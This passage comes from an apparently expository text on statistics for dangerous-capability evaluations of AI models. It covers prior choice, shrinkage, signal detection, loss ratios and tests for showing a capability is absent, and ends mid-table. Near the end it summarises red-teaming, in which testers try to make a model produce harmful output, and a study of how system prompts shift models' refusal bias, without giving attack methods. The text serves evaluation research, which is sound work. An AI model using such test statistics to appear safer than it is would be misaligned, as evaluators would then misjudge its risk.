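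Even with the penalty corrected, the curve still predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Real models occasionally fail them, and those few failures flatten the fitted slope. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon, by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

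METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others assumed no particular curve. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

One of these alternatives kept the penalty but pulled each model's slope toward the average slope instead of zero. Predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull became stronger, which led to the extreme case where every model has the same slope. To compare the methods, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Using the same slope for every model gave the lowest error on both measures, although several other methods came close.

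So a very strong pull toward a sensible value did better than no pull, and the original penalty failed because it pulled toward the wrong value. Using the common slope lowers the estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8. But the comparison averages over many models, most of them older, so a common slope could do better on average and still fit the newest models badly if their curves are unusually flat.

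### How small hospitals came to look average

The best-documented case of a badly chosen prior mean comes from American hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, ran a website, Hospital Compare, that reported each hospital's 30-day death rate for heart-attack patients. The national rate was about 15%. Some hospitals treated only a few such patients a year, so their raw death rates were very noisy. Even for a hospital with 79 patients, the median in one large data set, the standard error of a 15% rate is about 4 percentage points.

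Medicare's statisticians used a hierarchical model, which adjusted for how ill the patients were and pulled each hospital's estimated effect on the death rate toward the same national average. The estimates for the smallest hospitals moved furthest because those hospitals had the least data.

That would have been reasonable if small hospitals were average as a group. In *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found that death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia were lower at hospitals that treated more cases, even after adjusting for patients' risk factors. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) compared the Hospital Compare model's predictions with the records of 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated the average death rate at small hospitals, and adding the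 number of patients treated significantly improved its predictions.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, explain why the error was hard to see. The fitted model's estimated hospital effects showed no relationship with hospital size. The model had assumed this, and no small hospital had enough patients to contradict the assumption, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding. The model attributed the extra deaths at small hospitals to sicker patients instead.

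George and colleagues address this by checking predictions for groups. Each small hospital provides very little data, but thousands of them together provide plenty, and their combined death rate was clearly above the national average. The general rule is that if advice about a group is correct, the combined predictions for its members should not contradict it. George and colleagues fitted several models to two years of records and tested them on the following six months. The predictions passed only when the models let the expected death rate depend on the number of patients, staffing and the hospital's ability to perform heart procedures.

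AI evaluators can make the same check. Under the old prior in the running example, about one model in 40 would score 64 or more on the short test, so a single score of 64 could easily be luck. But if ten new models average 58, the old prior is almost certainly out of date, because under it the chance of an average that high is less than one in 5,000. The evaluators would learn this without a precise estimate for any of the ten.

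According to DOTmed's *New analysis finds Medicare program underestimates heart attack mortality rates*, the pull toward the prior expectation would make a poor small hospital look average and an excellent large one look worse than it was.

A committee of statisticians defended much of the official method in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). The agency that runs Medicare funded the work through a contract with Yale, but the committee was independent and the conclusions were its own. Critics had complained that the method masked the performance of small hospitals. The committee replied that raw rates vary much more than true quality, so it is appropriate to reduce the reported variation a lot when the true differences are small. It still recommended, as a top priority, that the agency consider pulling hospitals' estimates toward different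 averages according to their characteristics, which it noted was standard practice in other assessments of health facilities.

The committee was more cautious about using the number of patients a hospital treated for a particular condition. Experience may improve care, but good care may also attract patients, and a low number may mean that the model has not fully adjusted for how ill the patients were. Ash and colleagues therefore preferred to start with other characteristics, such as whether a hospital is rural or urban, or to use patient numbers from earlier years. They also noted that Medicare had asked how a hospital compared with the national standard for its kind of patients, while someone choosing a hospital wants to know where they are most likely to survive.

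An evaluator looking for dangerous models is more like the patient choosing a hospital. If models of a certain kind tend to be more capable, the evaluator has reason to expect the next one to be more capable too, whatever the cause. The committee's worry about causes matters more when the result is a grade that a hospital has to answer for. Later tests by George and colleagues support the critics' narrower claim that one national average gave inaccurate predictions for small hospitals.

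### Separate expectations for separate groups

AI evaluators can copy the hospital remedy by giving each new generation of models its own prior mean. Suppose five models from a new generation average 58 on the short test. Chance could easily have moved that average by about 3 points, so the evaluators should raise the variance of the sixth model's prior from 25 to 35. If the sixth model scores 64, its estimate is 61.5 and its chance of being above 60 is 65%.

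But the first model of a generation has no group to average. The evaluators can keep the prior centered on 50 and allow for the center being wrong, say with a standard deviation of 8. The total prior variance is then 25 + 64 = 89. A score of 64 now gives an estimate of 60.9 and a 58% chance that the model is above the threshold, close to what they would have concluded with the right prior.

This wider prior has a drawback when nothing has changed. If new models still center on 50, only 20% of those that score 64 are above the threshold, but the evaluators would assume 58% are. The wider prior protects evaluators against outdated expectations, but it also makes them more likely to mistake a lucky score for a sign of danger.

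Someone also has to choose the groups. A narrow group, such as one developer's reasoning models from the past six months, may be relevant but contain only two or three members, while a broad one may contain dozens of models, most of them obsolete. Developers could exploit a grouping that depends on something they control, such as how much testing a model has had.

### Priors that leave room for surprises

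Another remedy is to change the shape of the prior. A normal prior gives very little probability to values far from its center, so a surprising score counts mostly as noise, and the gap between the score and the estimate keeps growing as the score rises. A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to extreme values, so the estimate stays close to the score when the score is surprising enough.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a simple version for Meta, which runs thousands of experiments on its online products. Their method starts with a common prior variance for all experiments, then adjusts it separately for each one according to how far the result is from the prior mean. If d is that distance, the adjusted variance is (d² + τ²)/4, so a surprising result gets a wider prior. Putting this into the shrinkage formula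 gives:

distance pulled toward the prior mean = 4σ²d / (d² + τ² + 4σ²)

As d becomes very large, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so the pull approaches zero. With the variances in the running example, the pull is at most about 4.5 points for any score.

When d is small, though, the formula can move the estimate closer to the prior mean than a normal prior does. In the running example, this happens for any score within about 8.7 points of the prior mean. The table compares the old normal prior, the hybrid method with the same outdated center, and a normal prior with the correct center. Each cell gives the estimate and the probability that the model is above 60.

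| Score | Normal prior centered on 50 | Hybrid method centered on 50 | Normal prior centered on 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 52.0 (1.2%) | 51.2 (0.1%) | 56.0 (13%) |
| 58 | 54.0 (4.5%) | 53.8 (3.5%) | 58.0 (29%) |
| 64 | 57.0 (20%) | 59.6 (47%) | 61.0 (61%) |
| 70 | 60.0 (50%) | 66.2 (92%) | 64.0 (87%) |

The hybrid method removes most of the error caused by the outdated prior at a score of 64, but makes the error slightly worse at 58. The model with a true capability of 62 that happened to score 58 would look a little safer than before, with a 3.5% chance of being above the threshold, compared with 29% under the right prior. Heavy tails help with surprising scores, and 58 is not surprising enough. The hybrid percentages are approximate because the method uses the same score both to set the width of the prior and to estimate the capability.

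Heavy tails are more useful when one skill is exceptional and many others are mediocre. In the earlier cybersecurity example, partial pooling reduced a score of 70 to 55 because the group average was 40. If both variances are 25, the hybrid method reduces the score only to 67.

Mudd and colleagues tested several ways the prior can be wrong. In simulations with the correct prior, ordinary shrinkage was the best method, as theory predicts. As the true average moved away from the assumed one, ordinary shrinkage deteriorated much more than the hybrid method. When the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than leaving the results unadjusted.

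In another simulation, experimenters picked out results that were high on two related measures but estimated only one of them. Ordinary shrinkage pulled these estimates too far, because it ignored the evidence from the other measure. Evaluators would make this mistake if they singled out a model for doing well on two related tests and analyzed only one.

Meta also repeated 167 real experiments on new samples. Measured against the repeat results, ordinary shrinkage had an average error 12% lower than the raw estimates, and the hybrid method's was 21% lower. Ordinary shrinkage had pulled the estimates for the most successful experiments down too far. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that built the hybrid method, and they measure average error across many small commercial effects. Meta could also estimate the spread of its prior from a large collection of past experiments,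 and few dangerous-capability tests have anything comparable.

The horseshoe prior is a more extreme design for cases where most true values are zero and a few are large. Its density rises without limit at zero, so it shrinks small results very strongly, and its tails fall off only as 1/θ², so it barely changes large ones (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Horseshoe Priors and MDP*).

Their comparison with the Laplace prior, a more common choice, shows how a prior can shrink some estimates too little and others too much. The Laplace prior's peak at zero is finite, so it leaves some noise in the estimates of values that are really zero. It also pulls estimates of large values too far toward zero. In a search for real effects, the leftover noise leads to false alarms and the excess pull leads to misses.

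Polson and colleagues also discuss the best cut-off between noise and a real effect when the two kinds of error are equally harmful. For a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior and n tests, it is √log(πn/2) standard errors from zero, which is about 2.2 for 100 tests and 2.7 for 1,000. With noise of 5 points, a result in a set of 100 would have to be about 11 points above expectation to count as real. That is a demanding standard for a dangerous capability, where a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm.

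The horseshoe prior could work for a long list of narrow skills if the model is expected to be unremarkable at nearly all of them. It suits a succession of new models less well, because most are likely to be at least somewhat better than their predecessors, and the horseshoe would shrink estimates of those modest improvements.

### Reporting results under several priors

If evaluators can't agree on a prior, they can show what each reasonable choice would imply. The next table does this for a score of 64, varying the prior's center and keeping its spread at 5.

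| Center of the prior | Chance of being above 60, short test | Chance of being above 60, long test |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 8% | 57% |
| 50 | 20% | 70% |
| 54 | 39% | 81% |
| 58 | 61% | 89% |
| 62 | 80% | 95% |

On the short test, the estimated chance that the model is above the threshold depends heavily on the prior. It reaches 50% when the prior is centered on 56, so the evaluators can debate whether recent models support an expectation of 56 or more. On the long test, the chance is above 50% for every prior in the table, so more testing can settle the disagreement without anyone having to decide which prior is right.

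Ash and colleagues similarly suggested considering more flexible priors than a single normal distribution when estimating hospital death rates. They also suggested reporting the probability that a hospital's death rate exceeds a given level, along with the estimate itself.

METR's review of its own estimates examined errors in the assumed length of its tasks, as well as the choice of curve. When nobody had timed a person doing a task, a researcher estimated how long it would take, and about a fifth of these estimates were probably wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. A rough correction for this reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes.

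After that correction, the choice of curve mattered less. Three versions of the logistic curve and one quite different curve all gave a horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. But METR warns against relying on these numbers, because the size of the correction is very uncertain. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. For instance, leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the uncorrected estimate from 12 hours to a little over 7.

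A range of results is only as reliable as the priors used to produce it. If every prior comes from last year's models, the results may agree closely and all be too low. A developer that wants to release a model can also leave out priors that would block the release, so it helps to have someone else choose the priors before the test.

Sometimes the disagreement about the prior doesn't affect the decision. For a model that scores 64 on the short test, the priors in the table give anywhere from an 8% to an 80% chance that it is above the threshold. Evaluators who clear a model only when that chance is below 5% would flag this one under every prior. Those who flag a model only when the chance is at least 50% would have to settle their disagreement about the prior first.

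## Choosing the cut-off when a miss costs more than a false alarm

Evaluators who clear a model only when its chance of being above the threshold is below 5% are acting as if a miss were 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, whether or not they realize it. Evaluators who wait for a 50% chance before flagging a model are acting as if the two errors were equally harmful. Signal detection theory gives the exact relationship between the cut-off and the relative harm of the two errors.

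### Telling two models apart

Signal detection theory came out of military work on using radar to detect aircraft. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) explains it for intelligence analysts, drawing on a standard 1966 work by Green and Swets. Its central idea is that error rates depend both on how well an observer can distinguish a signal from noise and on how much evidence the observer wants before raising an alarm. The theory has a separate measure for each.

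The measure of how well a test distinguishes two cases is discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It is the distance between the average scores in the two cases, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the running example the noise is 5, so for two models with true capabilities of 58 and 62:

d′ = (62 − 58) / 5 = 0.8

If evaluators always judged the higher scorer in such a pair to be the more capable model, they would be right about 71% of the time.

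A d′ of 0.8 is low. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, list published values of 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Values of 3 or more are rare, but getting both error rates down to about 5% requires a d′ of a little over 3. Evaluators would need about 17 times as many independent tasks to distinguish 58 from 62 that well.

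The cut-off, also called the criterion, is the amount of evidence an observer requires. Moving it changes both error rates, as the table shows for the same two models and a danger threshold of 60.

| Score cut-off | Chance of flagging the model at 62 (hit) | Chance of flagging the model at 58 (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 8% |
| 60 | 66% | 34% |
| 55 | 92% | 73% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from the bottom left, where evaluators flag nothing, to the top right, where they flag everything. A test no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line, and a better test gives a curve that bends further toward the top left. The area under the curve equals the 71% from the paired comparison. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a simplified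 example of diagnosing glaucoma from eye pressure. A cut-off of 10 finds virtually every case but also flags many healthy people, while a cut-off of 35 flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of the cases.

Analysts can also work backward from observed error rates. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then:

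d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here c measures the criterion, and a lower value means more readiness to flag. The value of d′ is 0.8 in all three rows of the table, but c falls from 1 to 0 to −1.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to 13 language models deciding whether to refuse requests. They varied the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a user's request. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Three of the models were tested on only about 30 requests each, so their results are rough. Telling a team of evaluators to be more careful may have a similar effect. They would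 flag more models, both those that have crossed the threshold and those that haven't, without getting better at telling them apart.

### Weighing the two errors

The best cut-off follows from comparing the expected costs of flagging and clearing. Let p be the posterior probability that a model is at or above the threshold, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the model has an expected cost of p × C_M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Evaluators should therefore flag the model when:

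p × C_M ≥ (1 − p) × C_F

Writing L for the loss ratio, C_M / C_F, and rearranging gives:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + L)

A loss ratio of 1 means flagging at a probability of 50%, a ratio of 19 means flagging at 5%, and a ratio of 99 means flagging at 1%.

This derivation leaves out the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Safeguards cost money even when a model needs them, and clearing a safe model has benefits. The rule still works if C_M is how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to flag it, and C_F is how much worse it is to flag a safe model than to clear it.

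An equivalent version of the rule separates the test evidence from what the evaluators believed beforehand. Flag the model when:

p(x | dangerous) / p(x | safe) ≥ (1/L) × P(safe) / P(dangerous)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the score x for a dangerous model divided by its probability for a safe one. The right side is the inverse of the loss ratio multiplied by the prior odds that the model is safe. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving this formula in 1954.

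In the running example, the prior odds are about 43 to 1 that a model is safe. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, evaluators should flag a model only when its score is at least 43 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one. This cut-off falls to 2.3 at a loss ratio of 19 and to 0.43 at a loss ratio of 99, where evaluators should flag even some models whose scores are more typical of safe ones. Once the loss ratio is above 43, they should flag any model they haven't tested and use the test to find out which models they can clear.

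The prior odds can matter as much as the consequences of errors. Swets and colleagues describe how laboratories used HIV blood tests with the same cut-offs on groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If errors had the same consequences in every group, the required likelihood ratio should have varied from about 3,000 to nearly 1. The consequences also differed. Manufacturers had chosen the cut-offs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people.

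AI evaluators would make the same mistake if they kept one cut-off for successive generations of models. If a new generation centers on 58 instead of 50, the right score cut-off at a loss ratio of 19 falls from 58.4 to 50.4.

The next table applies the rule to the original example. The last two columns assume that evaluators test 10,000 models whose capabilities follow the prior. About 228 of those models would be dangerous.

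| Loss ratio | Flag when the probability is at least | Score cut-off | Chance of flagging a model at 50 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 0.003% | 213 | 9 |
| 19 | 5% | 58.4 | 4.7% | 58 | 1,013 |
| 99 | 1% | 53.6 | 24% | 13 | 2,863 |

If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss counts as 19, the 58.4 cut-off has a total loss of about 2,100 units. The total would be about 4,100 at a cut-off of 70 because of the extra misses, and about 3,100 at 53.6 because of the extra false alarms.

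The model with a true capability of 62 that scored 58 has a 4.5% posterior probability of being above the threshold. Evaluators with a loss ratio of 19 would clear it, though its score is less than half a point below their cut-off for flagging. With a ratio of 99, they would flag it. If it had scored 64, they would flag it at any loss ratio above about 4.

### What shrinkage does to the decision

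Evaluators often compare the best estimate with the threshold. In the running example, this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, because the posterior is normal and therefore symmetric, so its mean reaches 60 exactly when the chance of being above 60 reaches 50%. Evaluators who calculate an estimate of 57 and clear the model because 57 is below 60 have done the statistics correctly but have given a miss no more weight than a false alarm. On the short test, this policy misses about 94% of the dangerous models.

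The match is only approximate when the posterior is lopsided. In the earlier pass/fail example, the threshold was a success rate of 0.25 and the prior was Beta(1, 9). Four successes in ten attempts would put the posterior mean at the threshold, with a 47% chance that the true rate is higher. Flagging at that point implies a loss ratio of about 1.15, which treats a miss as only slightly worse than a false alarm.

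Comparing the raw score with the threshold instead doesn't avoid the problem, because it still implies a loss ratio. On the short test, a score of 60 corresponds to a 7.9% chance that the model is above the threshold, so the implied ratio is about 12. This happens to be more cautious than using the shrunken estimate. The implied ratio is about 4 on the long test, and about 1.6 on the short test if the prior is centered on 58. It would therefore change whenever evaluators changed the test or the kind of model, even if they hadn't decided to accept more or less risk.

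Shrinkage by itself does not harm the decision if every model has the same prior and the same test noise, because a higher score then always means a higher estimate and a higher probability of danger. At a loss ratio of 19, evaluators would flag the same models whether they flagged scores of at least 58.4, estimates of at least 54.2 or probabilities of at least 5%. They would go wrong only if they shrank the estimates but left the cut-off at 60.

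When priors differ, shrinkage can also change the order of the models. Suppose one model scores 58 and comes from a generation centered on 50, while another scores 54 and comes from a generation centered on 58. The second model has a 13% chance of being above the threshold, compared with 4.5% for the first. With a loss ratio of 19, evaluators should flag only the second model, despite its lower score.

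Differences in testing can even mean that the model with the higher estimate (posterior mean) is less likely to be above the threshold. Suppose two models from the same generation, centered on 50, both score 55, one on the short test and one on the long test. The long test leaves the estimate closer to the score, at 54 instead of 52.5, but it also leaves much less uncertainty. The model that took it therefore has only a 0.4% chance of being above 60, compared with 1.7% for the other. At a loss ratio of 99, evaluators should clear the model with the higher estimate and flag the one with the lower estimate.

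### Rules that try to avoid stating costs

Many organizations would rather not say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The best-known method that doesn't require this number is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which sets a maximum acceptable rate for one kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible.

The cut-off depends greatly on which error evaluators choose to limit. Scientists usually limit false alarms, often to 5%. If evaluators did this for models just below 60, the cut-off would be a score of 68.2, which in the running example corresponds to a loss ratio of only 1.5. If they limited misses to 5% for models exactly at 60, the hardest dangerous models to catch, the cut-off would be 51.8, which corresponds to a loss ratio of about 200. Evaluators who adopt the usual 5% rule without asking which error it limits could therefore choose a policy that is badly wrong.

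Limiting one error rate can also hide how high the other becomes. Scurich and colleagues show this for airport screening, where officials want to give low-risk passengers quicker checks. If d′ is 1 and no more than 1% of higher-risk passengers may get the quicker checks, about 90% of low-risk passengers will have to go through the ordinary ones. If the limit is raised to 10%, about 60% of low-risk passengers will still get the ordinary checks.

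The Neyman–Pearson approach does not need a prior, so evaluators who can't agree on what to expect from a new model can still agree on a limit. But they will use the same cut-off for a small, obviously weak model as for the most advanced one, ignoring what they know about both.

Minimax is a more pessimistic rule. It chooses the cut-off with the lowest expected cost in the worst case, considering every possible true capability. The worst cases are models right around the threshold, because tests misjudge these most often. Let q be the chance that a model at 60 scores below the cut-off. If the cost of a false alarm is 1, the expected cost of a miss at 60 is L × q, and the expected cost of a false alarm just below 60 is 1 − q. Raising the cut-off increases L × q and reduces 1 − q, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

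L × q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1 / (1 + L)

With a loss ratio of 19, q is 5% and the cut-off is again 51.8. With a ratio of 99, the cut-off is 48.4, and evaluators would flag a model at 50 about 63% of the time. Minimax requires no prior, but the cut-off still depends on the loss ratio, so the method doesn't help people who are unwilling to state one. It also bases the cut-off entirely on models close to the threshold, even if nearly all models are far below it.

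Evaluators could instead limit the share of cleared models that are dangerous. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied this kind of limit for automated filters, such as those that allow or block messages. They compared three ways of choosing the cut-off across 47 combinations of filter and data set, with limits from 5% to 50%.

Treating the filter's scores as accurate probabilities broke the limit on the harmful share of allowed messages in 42% of the cases with a measurable result. In one case with a limit of 15%, about 61% of the allowed messages were harmful. Picking a cut-off that met the limit on a set of labeled examples broke it 52% of the time on new data. A method called Learn Then Test, which accepts a cut-off only if the labeled examples give strong statistical evidence that it meets the limit, broke it in 7.8% of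 cases. However, this method often found no acceptable cut-off, in which case the filter has to block everything. With a limit of 5%, it found one for only 21% of the combinations tested.

These filters learned from hundreds of labeled examples, and in most of the data sets about half of the examples were positive. Nobody has hundreds of frontier models whose true status is known, and dangerous models may be rare. In the running example only 2.3% of models are above the threshold, so evaluators could meet a 5% limit by clearing every model without testing any.

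A tighter limit still allows some poor decisions because it applies to an average. If evaluators clear every model that scores below 60 on the short test, about 0.9% of the cleared models are dangerous. But a model that scores just under 60 has nearly an 8% chance of being dangerous, and evaluators clear it because the many low scorers bring down the average. A developer could exploit this by submitting many obviously safe models. The cost-weighted rule avoids this weakness because it applies the same standard to each model separately.

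### Objections to setting a loss ratio

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Nobody has seen the worst harms from AI misuse, and even in familiar fields people avoid putting a number on this trade-off. Swets and colleagues ask how many safe people psychiatrists should hospitalize to avoid releasing one patient who turns out to be violent, and note that no court has ever answered with a number.

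They reply that every cut-off implies some view of costs, so refusing to discuss costs only hides that view. These hidden views can differ widely. In a survey of medical directors at AIDS counseling and testing centers, a quarter would begin discussing reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it was at least 95%. Under the cost-weighted rule, those two cut-offs imply loss ratios that differ by a factor of about 100.

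Leaving the cut-off to individual judgment produces similar disagreement. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked more than 250 technicians to look for cracks. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Some technicians were also much better than others at finding cracks, but Swets and colleagues attribute the spread in false alarms to a complete lack of control over where technicians set their cut-offs.

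Evaluators can do better than this without a precise loss ratio. Suppose they agree only that it lies between 19 and 99. On the short test, they should then flag every model that scores 58.4 or more and clear every model that scores below 53.6. The exact ratio affects the decision only for the roughly 19% of models that score in between.

A rough estimate of the ratio of a miss's cost to a false alarm's is much better than treating the two errors as equally costly. If the true ratio is 99 and evaluators use the cut-off for a ratio of 19, their total cost is about 1.6 times the minimum. If they use the cut-off for equal costs, it is about five times the minimum.

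There is also a case for settling the ratio before a test, because a dramatic mistake can distort people's later judgment. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark failed to detect two Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The next year the crew of the USS Vincennes, another American warship in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the earlier miss probably made commanders readier to raise an alarm. This is speculation about two events with many possible causes, but he also cites laboratory evidence that people move their cut-off when the consequences of errors change.

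A more technical objection is that the rule flags nearly every model if a miss is bad enough, which is true on a weak test. With a loss ratio of 999, the short-test cut-off falls to 48.1, and evaluators flag a typical model at 50 about 64% of the time. With a ratio of 9,999, they flag it about 90% of the time.

Such large ratios often come from treating the damage in a disaster as the cost of a miss. In the earlier illustration, a disaster would cost $200 billion, but the expected cost of a miss was $200 million. If a false alarm costs $10 million, the loss ratio is 20. Using the full damage would make it 20,000.

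If the ratio really is very high, evaluators can improve the test. With the long test, evaluators using a ratio of 999 would flag a model at 50 only about 6% of the time. They can also set several cut-offs for different responses, as doctors do when they respond to a suspicious mammogram with another scan or an earlier follow-up instead of immediate surgery. A model with a moderately worrying score could get further testing, which costs much less than a long delay to its release. If the test still can't bring the probability of danger low enough, flagging nearly every model is the right decision at that ratio.

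When the danger is rare, most positive results can be false even after a follow-up test. Swets and colleagues describe a calculation for workplace HIV screening in the early 1990s, with about three infections per 1,000 employees. An employee who tested positive on both the initial test and a more accurate confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of being infected.

The remaining objection is that false alarms can also make people less safe. Missing a crack in an airplane wing could kill everyone on board, but cracks are so rare that grounding planes at the slightest sign of one would ground an unworkable number of sound planes. One proposed detector for explosives in luggage had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but by one estimate it would raise five million false alarms in ordinary use for every real bomb it found.

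The loss ratio can include much of this harm. Counting the harm to cyber defenders who go without a restricted model, for instance, increases the loss from a false alarm and so lowers the ratio. The prior odds already account for how rare the danger is, so the rule gives a higher cut-off when dangerous models are less common.

Ignored warnings are harder to account for because the harm they do depends on the total number of false alarms. Swets and colleagues report that cockpit warning systems produced so many false alarms that officials asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was real. In the running example, one alarm in seven is real at a loss ratio of 19, and one in 14 at a ratio of 99.

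Suppose people act on every alarm at the 58.4 cut-off but on only three in four at 53.6, because they have stopped trusting the alarms. The lower cut-off would then lead to safeguards for about 161 of the 228 dangerous models, compared with 170 at the higher one. Evaluators who expect this reaction have to estimate how people will respond at each cut-off and compare the total harm, because they can't fix the harm from a false alarm in advance and apply the rule to one model at a time. Buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly skipped this comparison and specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms.

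## What few or no successes in testing can rule out

A strict cut-off is useful only if a test can bring the probability of danger below it. Many tests for dangerous capabilities consist of a few attempts at a hard task. If the model fails every time, how reassuring that is depends largely on the number of attempts.

### Presuming that the model is dangerous

A significance test starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be surprising if it were true. Scientists usually presume that there is no effect. If evaluators likewise presume that a capability is absent, they will clear every dangerous model that their test is too small to detect.

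Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, reverse the presumption. Let p be the model's success rate on a dangerous task and p₀ the limit, the lowest rate that would count as dangerous. The null hypothesis is that p is at or above p₀. If the model succeeds k times in n independent attempts, the evaluators calculate:

P(k or fewer successes in n attempts, if p = p₀)

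They clear the model only if this probability, the p-value, is 5% or less. The test is one-sided because only a low number of successes counts against the presumption. The calculation uses a rate of exactly p₀ because, among dangerous models, one that is only just dangerous is the most likely to get a low result by luck. The chance of missing any dangerous model is therefore at most 5%. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach with the limit placed on misses.

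If a model fails all n attempts, the p-value for a hypothesized success rate of p₀ is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence against a 10% rate. Ruling out a 5% rate at the 5% significance level takes 59 straight failures.

The same formula gives an upper bound, the highest rate that a clean result leaves open:

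upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten of its attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. For larger tests with no successes, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

Someone misusing a model can often try again, so a 26% success rate would give them a 95% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Even a 5% rate would give them a 64% chance in 20 attempts. The limit may therefore have to be very low if retrying takes little effort or money and failed attempts don't get the attacker caught.

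Requiring no successes also restricts many safe models. If the limit is 5%, a model with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 attempts without a success. A longer test can allow a few successes and still keep misses to 5%, as the next table shows.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
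| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The last column is the test's power, its chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Low power leads to missed effects in most research, but here it leads to false alarms, because a model stays restricted until the test shows that it is safe. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and concluded that several widely cited ones had reported the absence of a capability with too little data to support the accompanying policy claims.

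The one-sided test doesn't account for what evaluators expected beforehand. In the earlier pass/fail example, with a threshold of 25% and a Beta(1, 9) prior, a model that fails all ten attempts has a p-value of 5.6%, so the test doesn't clear it. The posterior probability that its success rate is above 25% is only 0.4%. Much of the difference comes from the prior, since a uniform prior would give a posterior probability of 4.2%.

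### How far a clean result should move the odds

A 5% limit on misses also does not reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accounts for both how bad each kind of error is and the prior odds. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and its central result is a special case of one that medical statisticians published in 1983. The paper is useful for its implications about the size of safety tests.

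Kaur's examples come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. The rate in question is how often they succeed, but the arithmetic is the same for a model's success rate on a dangerous task. Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of u and an acceptable one has a lower rate of v. After n independent prompts with no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is:

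P(clean result | unsafe) / P(clean result | acceptable) = [(1 − u) / (1 − v)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If u is 0.1% and v is 0.05%, no successes across all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who started with even odds that the model was unsafe would still put the probability at about 43%.

Under the cost-weighted rule, evaluators should clear the model once the odds that it is unsafe fall to 1/L. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. The second column of the table gives Kaur's sample sizes for that case, assuming that an acceptable model's harm rate is half the unsafe rate. Each of the other two columns changes one assumption.

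| Unsafe harm rate | Clean trials needed, Kaur's assumptions | If an acceptable model never produces harm | If the prior odds are 43 to 1 that the model is safe |
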